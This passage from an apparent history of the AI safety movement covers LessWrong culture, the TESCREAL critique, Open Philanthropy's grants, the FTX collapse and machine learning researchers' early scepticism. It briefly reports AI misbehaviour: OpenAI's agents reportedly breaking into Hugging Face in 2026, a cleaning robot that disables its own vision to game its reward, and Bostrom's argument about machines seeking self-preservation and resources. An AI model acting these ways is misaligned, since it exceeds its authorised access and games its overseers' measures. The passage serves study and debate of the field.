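Other words work in the same way. Members "update" on evidence and "revise their priors", and they call a dangerous idea an "information hazard". Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains the phrase "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to its most extreme conclusion. Outsiders are "normies", and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts "anti-AI normies" with "AI safety insiders" even while urging the two to work together. People on the edge of the community may be called "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". Frickel and Gross expect members of a movement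 to argue about who they are, and this community has a particularly rich vocabulary for doing so. As a result, an outsider with a good objection may not know how to phrase it so that members take it seriously.

Some insiders doubt that community members form their views mainly by reasoning. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum member aog finds views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread more through friendships and popular essays than through independent thought. The writer adds that this happens with most subjects, and that good new worldviews often need a group of like-minded people to develop them. The correlation doesn't prove that the views spread socially, since people who reason well from the same evidence would also agree.

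### An epistemic culture

In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began to study the community from outside. According to *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023), they read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. They then listed the research, fellowships, community-building and institutions that funders were paying for, and described what the money had produced. They borrowed the idea of an epistemic culture, the practices by which a group makes knowledge and passes it on, from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina.

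*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four sites. The first is online community-building, which includes LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, look for people to discuss it with, and end up with a job in the field. The second is forecasting, in which organisations hire professionals to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If the model gets there early, some in the field take it as a reason to put more money into safety. The third is research on topics such as unexpected abilities in larger models and the alignment of systems with human values. The fourth is prize competitions, with pools of up to $1 million. Organisers increasingly attach them to academic computer science conferences, which introduces the subject to researchers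 who have never visited the forums.

Ahmed reports that Sam Bowman, a New York University computer scientist then on leave at Anthropic, said most advocates of AI safety came from effective altruist, longtermist and existential risk circles. A growing number of newcomers had no such ties, but they still passed through institutions that those circles had shaped. This is the study's most useful finding for the theory of movements, because it shows how a forum can influence people who have never read it when its early members design the fellowships and pick the prize questions.

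Because the researchers started from funding, they got the clearest view of the institutions it had built. Their method can map those institutions and the links between them, but it reveals little about what individual members privately believe or how many changed their minds because of a forum post.

Computer scientists speak of algorithmic monoculture when many companies build on the same few AI models and so inherit the same faults. Ahmed asked whether the ideas behind AI safety might similarly crowd out others. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Chinese and American experts had proposed that companies spend up to 30 per cent of their research budgets on AI safety. Ahmed suggested that known problems, such as discrimination by hiring software, might lose priority if companies did so.

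Later counts support part of this. In *Whose Safety*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. This gap arises partly because the study defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. Safety could also have overtaken ethics without reducing the number of ethics papers.

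Insularity may also have affected standards of proof. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built an intellectual world of their own, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. A small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found no references to an independent replication, outside audit or external test of the main claim in ten alignment papers, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. One person coded the sample, and without a comparison set of ordinary machine learning papers, it is hard to say whether safety researchers check one another's work less than other machine learning researchers do.

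### The TESCREAL argument

A harsher criticism concerns where the ideas came from. It was made by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, while singularitarians expect superintelligence fairly soon and want to steer it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations on it.

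Gebru and Torres use the bundle to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things that people can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says that racist and ableist attitudes therefore persist among the people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. Silva, who accepts this account, adds that believers think a technology that could create paradise could also destroy humanity, so they conclude that they must build it before someone less careful does. On this reading, the fear of AI helped to start the race. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered some support for that, writing that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and helped the AI company DeepMind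 get funding.

In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls speaking at Bostrom's institute and publishing dozens of articles in defence of longtermism. By the end of 2019, Torres had come to think it was bad philosophy that could justify extreme acts. Some researchers in AI ethics go further, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023). They trace all concern about alignment to eugenics and hold that this origin makes it morally and intellectually illegitimate.

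Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share several premises. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people can share premises without sharing a creed, and many effective altruists fear AI while rejecting transhumanism. The overlap between LessWrong and effective altruism is also large but partial. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7 per cent) called themselves effective altruists.

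Brennan also denies that the fear depends on adding up trillions of future lives. Worried people generally expect the danger well before 2100, which also counts against Ahmed's description of the British summit as looking "hundreds of years" ahead. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan's own example shows that this goes too far. Given the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes extinction, Brennan writes that a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while other people should give climate change only somewhat more priority. The probability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from philosophy.

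James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the political left. They share some of the criticisms, certainly those of the technology elite, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has had a progressive wing that the acronym leaves out, and that a history that includes only the reactionary members will find reactionary roots. They consider the whole approach a conspiracy theory, and were still disputing it in November 2025 on the podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

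*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the critics who use the term TESCREAL a 23-letter acronym of their own and traces their views back to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. One commenter asked whether it was satire. Another doubted that secular people who find the singularity silly were taking sides in an old theological quarrel, but added that TESCREAL was no more coherent, since the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is.

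A narrower claim holds up better against these objections. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) groups only three beliefs (transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism) and grants that neither existential risk studies nor effective altruism is uniform. The mailing lists confirm that transhumanism and the worry about superintelligence grew up among the same people. The link to eugenics is more contested. *Superintelligence* does discuss raising human intelligence by selecting embryos, which some members themselves call "liberal eugenics", though parents choosing among embryos differs from states sterilising citizens.

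### The charge of sectarianism

Journalists were comparing LessWrong to a cult by 2012. Some current and former members have said the same of parts of the community. Many members believe they belong to one of the few groups with a chance of saving humanity, and the strain of that responsibility contributed to several mental health crises.

Critics of LessWrong often cite an episode from July 2010. A user called Roko suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might punish simulated copies of people who had heard of this idea but had not helped to build the superintelligence, because the threat would give them a reason to help. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post because he feared it would distress readers, and he banned the topic for five years, which made it famous. The ban was at odds with the community's pride in debating anything. However, it is weak evidence that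 LessWrong was a sect, because a sect would be more likely to teach a frightening doctrine than to suppress it.

The Zizians, a splinter group that came under suspicion in 2025 over four killings, are a more serious case. Their founder, Ziz LaSota, had read and commented on LessWrong, and the group formed around the Bay Area community before turning against it. The site and its meetups eventually banned them. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, compared their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Brennan's general answer is that every large enough movement contains people who do evil. That is fair for one group among thousands of members, but it does not explain why this community's ideas about the end of the world appealed to the Zizians.

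Yudkowsky had anticipated the accusation that LessWrong was a cult, warning in the Sequences that any cause will drift towards becoming one unless its members resist. There is some evidence that LessWrong's early members did resist. For a time, the site's most popular post was an assessment of the Singularity Institute in which Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell advised donors not to support the institute. Within a few years, Karnofsky was directing AI safety grants for one of the field's largest funders.

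## Effective altruist money and the building of a field

Holden Karnofsky had known about the Singularity Institute for years before he advised donors not to support it. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld started the charity evaluator GiveWell and met several admirers of Yudkowsky's work. Some of them later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the institute was a good use of donors' money, but he planned to attend its Singularity Summit and learn more.

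### The case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, so Karnofsky (2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it.

The institute hoped to find a mathematical description of goals that suit humans and to build it into the first superintelligence. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that this plan would get only one trial.

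Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. A tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't pursuing a goal. He saw no reason why a very intelligent machine couldn't work the same way, and complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent. If he was right, Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and gathering resources would not apply to such a machine.

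A systems administrator commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that tools routinely become agents, because once a program reliably gives the right answer, its owner lets it act on that answer to avoid having to approve every step. This reply has held up better than the post's objection, since AI companies now sell agents.

Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justifies a donation, and noted that leading people at the institute rejected it too. His remaining complaints concerned management. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with them. He told LessWrong's readers that when he first phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. He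 still considered existential risk a fairly promising area for donors.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky traced his earlier scepticism to his assumption that every important topic has a community of recognised experts. No such experts had endorsed the institute, so he inferred that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down.

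He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues took no interest in the danger or feared looking unserious if they discussed it, but they did not seem to have a particular argument against it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was close to what the institute had been saying without much success. Instead, public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and no AI researcher he read relied on the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that the hidden objections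 did not exist.

Technical progress also affected him, though he ranked it below the experts' reaction. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had imagined that people could inspect a tool's reasoning, but deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers.

Karnofsky was not persuaded when the arguments came from Yudkowsky's institute, but much the same arguments persuaded him when an Oxford philosopher made them and a Berkeley professor agreed. A sociologist would attribute that to status. Karnofsky would say that the reception of the philosopher's book was evidence about whether good counterarguments existed, which is a sensible way for a non-expert to reason. Both can be true. Advances in AI may also have helped the book win readers, so his account does not clearly separate the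 two explanations of how the worry spread.

Sustained contact with effective altruists also played a part. Karnofsky had once thought that many of them were too ready to accept extraordinary conclusions from simple logic. But in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he described them as the closest thing his organisation had to a natural "peer group".

That organisation was Open Philanthropy, which had begun inside GiveWell in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. Its money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 it made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, justified the decision by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause:

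- Importance. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would, within 20 years, change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had.
- Neglectedness. He had feared that Musk's $10 million gift and the publicity around Bostrom's book had already filled the gap. But few people at the organisations working on the danger had much experience in mainstream machine learning, and he knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, apart from Musk, who had turned to OpenAI.
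- Tractability. This had been his biggest reservation, since the technology might be more than a century away. Conversations with researchers persuaded him that some technical problems were ready for work, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it.

None of this depended on Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, and at first he committed a larger share of his senior staff's time than of the donors' money.

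### Lessons from other movements

Muehlhauser had been reading sociology, and in July 2014 he interviewed Scott Frickel for MIRI. He asked who could put the theory of scientific and intellectual movements to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, and said that "winning ideas are ideas whose champions strategically organize support for their projects". Frickel offered no plan for AI, and Muehlhauser looked for one in history after he left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015.

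Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as of mid-2016. His main finding was that the obvious methods often work. Donors can fund workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres to start an academic field, or student clubs, local gatherings and popular media to start an advocacy movement.

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that American doctors did not much want to discuss. Theologians and philosophers took them up full time, and foundations paid for their first research centres. By the time government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had established themselves as the experts. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required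 a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million in funding had probably played a major role in the field's growth. The parallel with AI was close, because Karnofsky had just concluded that no established field held the relevant expertise.

The conservative legal movement showed what donors could achieve by being patient. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics courses for judges, which 40 per cent of American federal judges had attended by 1990. The Federalist Society recruited law students through debates and conferences. A 1980 report to one of the movement's funders urged donors to compete in universities, ignore short-term gains, and depend less on business.

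Cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines) were cautionary examples. Early advocates of both sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. One cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser warned might be biased, describes how cryobiologists changed their societies' rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very uncertain how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful.

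Open Philanthropy did most of what these cases suggest. It built up research before it sought a wide audience, and it courted machine learning researchers, whereas cryonics advocates had insulted established scientists. But it had chosen this strategy in 2016, before Muehlhauser finished his history, so the history supported a course already under way. Open Philanthropy did not follow the conservative lawyers' lesson about keeping a distance from business when it gave $30 million to an AI company.

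### What the money bought

The grants grew from about a million dollars to more than a hundred million in a little over a decade. These are some of the best known:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | Research grants, alongside Musk's $10 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | A new research centre under Stuart Russell |
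| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | A say in the company's approach to safety, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | Policy research in Washington |
| 2025 | Redwood Research | $36.6 million | Ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
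| 2026 | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Public data on the progress of AI |
| 2026 | Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research under Geoffrey Irving |

In 2012, Karnofsky told donors not to fund MIRI. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was the most controversial, because OpenAI was trying to build the technology the grant's donors feared. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025.

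Much smaller sums brought new people into the field. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran courses and research programmes for students, received over $1.5 million. An early version of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers, carried the initiative's name. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.1 million to the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, who have long ranked work on AI risk near the top of their recommendations. From 2018 Open Philanthropy funded doctoral students in machine learning through a fellowship. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

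One donor was therefore paying for part of every step from the campus club to the first job, and both the places of recruitment and the salaries fit Frickel and Gross's account. Open Philanthropy's movement-building team reported that its grantees were bringing promising people into such work "at a good rate", and that it had begun to spend less time evaluating grants. A funder that measures success by the number of recruits learns less about whether the argument that recruited them is sound. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that some of the harms these donors fear may appear only in the future, which limits feedback on whether their strategy works.

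### The FTX collapse and the recovery

For most of 2022 the field had a second large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the best-known effective altruist to have set out to get rich in order to give the money away. His Future Fund opened that February and had committed more than $130 million to AI safety and other causes by the end of June. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its leaders' views on AI.

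FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and many people who had planned their year around its grants never received them. Others had already spent their grants and faced demands from lawyers recovering the money for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in this area while it worked out how much a field with one large donor could afford.

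The damage to effective altruism's name lasted longer than the shortage of money. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruism label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point".

Funding has since grown to many times its old level. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In early September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352 million committed in August alone. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute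 led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation.

Coefficient attributes this urgency partly to rapid progress in AI. The rival explanation therefore fits the spending of 2026 better than the decision of 2016, in which Karnofsky gave more weight to what respected people thought.

### Research and protest

PauseAI reported about $600,000 in total for 2023 to 2026. Coefficient's commitments in August 2026 were nearly 600 times as large. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because researchers need salaries and expensive computing while marchers mostly volunteer. But it still shows that the largest donor preferred funding research to funding protest.

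In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that publicity about the danger had already led to some inaccurate coverage, and that more of it could bring premature or harmful regulation. The history of cryonics gave another reason to avoid publicity, because a field that courts the public too early may lose the scientists it needs. Berger's reason is more general. He told Smith that philanthropy is the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical argument but that a majority would not necessarily vote for, and a donor who thinks this way will not start by trying to win a majority.

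For these reasons Open Philanthropy was cautious about campaigning on AI, but it was willing to support campaigning on other issues. Five weeks before it made AI risk a priority, it announced grants to support corporate cage-free reforms, which animal welfare groups win by putting public pressure on companies that buy eggs. It also paid for historical research on activism, including a study of philanthropy and American student movements.

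PauseAI argues that alignment research may not be finished in time. If companies can build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, only governments can stop them, and governments act when enough voters demand it. On this view, a donor who funds research while the companies keep building is relying entirely on the research being finished first.

American environmentalism, another of Muehlhauser's cases, gives evidence for each side. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The first Earth Day, in 1970, reportedly drew 20 million people to about 12,000 local events, though Muehlhauser suspected that the figure was too high. Large donors helped with hardly any of those events, and most of the major environmental laws date from that period. But Senator Henry Jackson, with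 almost no help from the movement's leading organisations, secured the passage of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which Muehlhauser counts among the movement's greatest successes. Foundations also gave seed money to nearly every environmental organisation founded in those years, so modest grants to protest groups might have had a large effect.

Campos and Schiff also contrast AI safety with climate change and animal welfare, which reached the public early as social problems. In their account, the donors behind AI safety treated AI as a technical problem and built an elite-led project. Campos and Schiff think this project has much to learn from longer-lasting social movements.

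The old reluctance to seek publicity has weakened. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. The $10 million budget is more than 16 times PauseAI's reported total.

### The charge that billionaires manufactured the concern

Fortune reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had called public distrust of AI manufactured. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of the groups' money to a few donors close to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into work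 on existential risk from AI.

In 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post published the figures with a complaint about "AI doomerism" from the head of Build American AI, a lobbying group itself backed by wealthy AI investors. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a reply on the blog Pixel Envy, called the Post's article deceptive.

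Weiss-Blatt's figure is plausible. Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, and its 2026 commitments would take the three-year total past $1.5 billion. The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion is not plausible as spending on fear of AI. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its whole history, including large sums for global health and farm animals. The Bull Moose Project counted only $611 million, about a tenth of its total, as going to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

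The grants show that a handful of rich people paid for most of the field, but not that these donors created the public's distrust, much of which concerns jobs or privacy rather than extinction. Most of the money went to laboratories, university centres and fellowships, which the public rarely hears about. If spending produced public alarm, the alarm should have grown when Coefficient doubled its commitments in 2025. Yet the awareness gap that Andrea Miotti described was still there in April 2026, and PauseAI UK's sign-ups did not surge until that September.

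A more careful version of the charge, that donors decide years in advance which experts will be ready to explain an AI failure, is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate, and one was Redwood Research. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days alongside two researchers from the evaluation group METR. Donors did not cause the breach, but Berger accepts that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

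The donors' own interests count somewhat against Sacks's theory. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. A scare that halted the industry would cost them a great deal. The larger worry may be that such donors will fund criticism only up to a point, and that the next wave of money will come from sources even closer to the companies. An estimate from May 2026 put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion if both companies listed their shares, which Anthropic has since done. TNW points out that a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for scrutinizing AI companies just when scrutiny mattered most. The kind of pause PauseAI demands could well cause such a fall.

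## Machine learning researchers and the extinction argument

Donors could pay for research on superintelligence, but they needed machine learning researchers to do it. Leaders of that profession had already considered the extinction argument and set it aside. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its 25 members talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

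### The 2009 panel

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They associated these fears with lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists. The subgroup that examined these fears wanted scientists to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to concentrate on nearer problems, such as privacy and computer viruses that learn. The report mentioned scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable but did not explain them.

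The field's slow pace probably explains much of the calm. The biologists of 1975 met during a moratorium, soon after learning to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. At least one, the Chicago computer scientist David McAllester, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves, according to a newspaper report cited in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

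AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* also lists Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich as members, and all three took part in the later dispute.

### Overpopulation on Mars

By 2015 Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview that February, published in Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody could do anything productive about the Mars problem yet, he argued, even if pollution might one day kill many settlers there and ignoring the problem would look callous. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

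The remark, which people remember as a joke about how far off the danger is, was also about method. Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had read more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. He couldn't see how to work on making the new algorithms safe without knowing what they would be, and he worried more about jobs. His example is now out of date, because machine translation has improved enormously since then.

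Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whose agreement with Bostrom had impressed Karnofsky, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he reasoned, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also rejected Ng's comparison with Mars, because companies were already spending heavily on more capable machines. He thought the situation was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

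The asteroid comparison is a better reply to the point about distance than to the point about method. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but in 2015 nobody could describe the machine that researchers were supposed to make safe.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* met similar resistance, and many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy. In November 2014, Edge.org published a conversation called "The Myth of AI", which was partly about the book. MIRI replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had misunderstood the argument and probably hadn't had time to read the book. This was a fair complaint about careless critics, but a careful critic could still object that a thought experiment about paperclips gave engineers nothing to measure.

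### A critic from inside the field

Russell had the standing among AI researchers that Bostrom lacked. He had written the standard textbook with Peter Norvig of Google, and in April 2014 he joined Hawking in warning the public. He complained that AI researchers built machines that were ever better at achieving a goal but left the choice of goal to someone else, so they could blame the goal when a machine made a terrible decision. He fits Frickel and Gross's first proposition better than Bostrom does because he was an eminent scholar who objected to the main tendency of his own field.

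Russell wanted his colleagues to build intelligence that was provably aligned with human values, not to stop their work. In a 2014 comment published by the Future of Humanity Institute, he wrote that nobody in the field wanted to regulate basic research, which seemed "infeasible and misdirected". As deep learning took over the field, some of its younger practitioners dismissed him, despite his standing, as a representative of an older kind of AI.

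### Puerto Rico and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought both sides together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with money and help from Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre he had co-founded. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. They scheduled sessions on jobs and the law alongside one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", in which Bostrom and Musk spoke and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind.

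Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz, spoke in the same session. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation, because Selman had helped write the sceptical report and attributed the change to technical progress.

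More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign an open letter that followed the meeting, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Cambridge centre's announcement of 11 January. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the three leading figures of deep learning. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not use the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "safety", and Etzioni, who thought fears of superintelligence were exaggerated, could sign it alongside Yudkowsky.

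Four days later, Musk gave the $10 million, most of it for technical research (CSER, 2015). Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him explaining that he gave because leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important". The signatories had agreed to something milder, but Musk's reading of the letter led to the field's first large gift.

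Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37, which shared about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. A MIRI researcher won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams studied the effect of AI on the economy and ways for AI systems to explain their decisions. Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, received money to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers never anticipated.

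### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The following year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered engineers a place to begin. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The team wrote about accidents, meaning harmful results that the designers did not intend, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
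- Reward hacking. Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. The robot must handle a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but people can't check every decision it makes.
- Safe exploration. While trying out mopping techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift. It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

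Even protecting the vase from the robot is hard. The designers could penalise the robot according to how much the room has changed, but it would then resist every change, including those that people make. They could instead compare the room with how it would be if the robot had stood still. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because stopping suddenly may be dangerous.

Another approach is to penalise influence, measured by how precisely the robot controls its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds only one bit of influence, however much harm it does, because it has only two settings.

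Like Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi, the robot has a goal that omits things people care about, but researchers can run experiments on the robot's version of the problem. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and cited critics who found discussions of such scenarios speculative and imprecise. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "Futurist Community" whose work was more philosophical than theirs.

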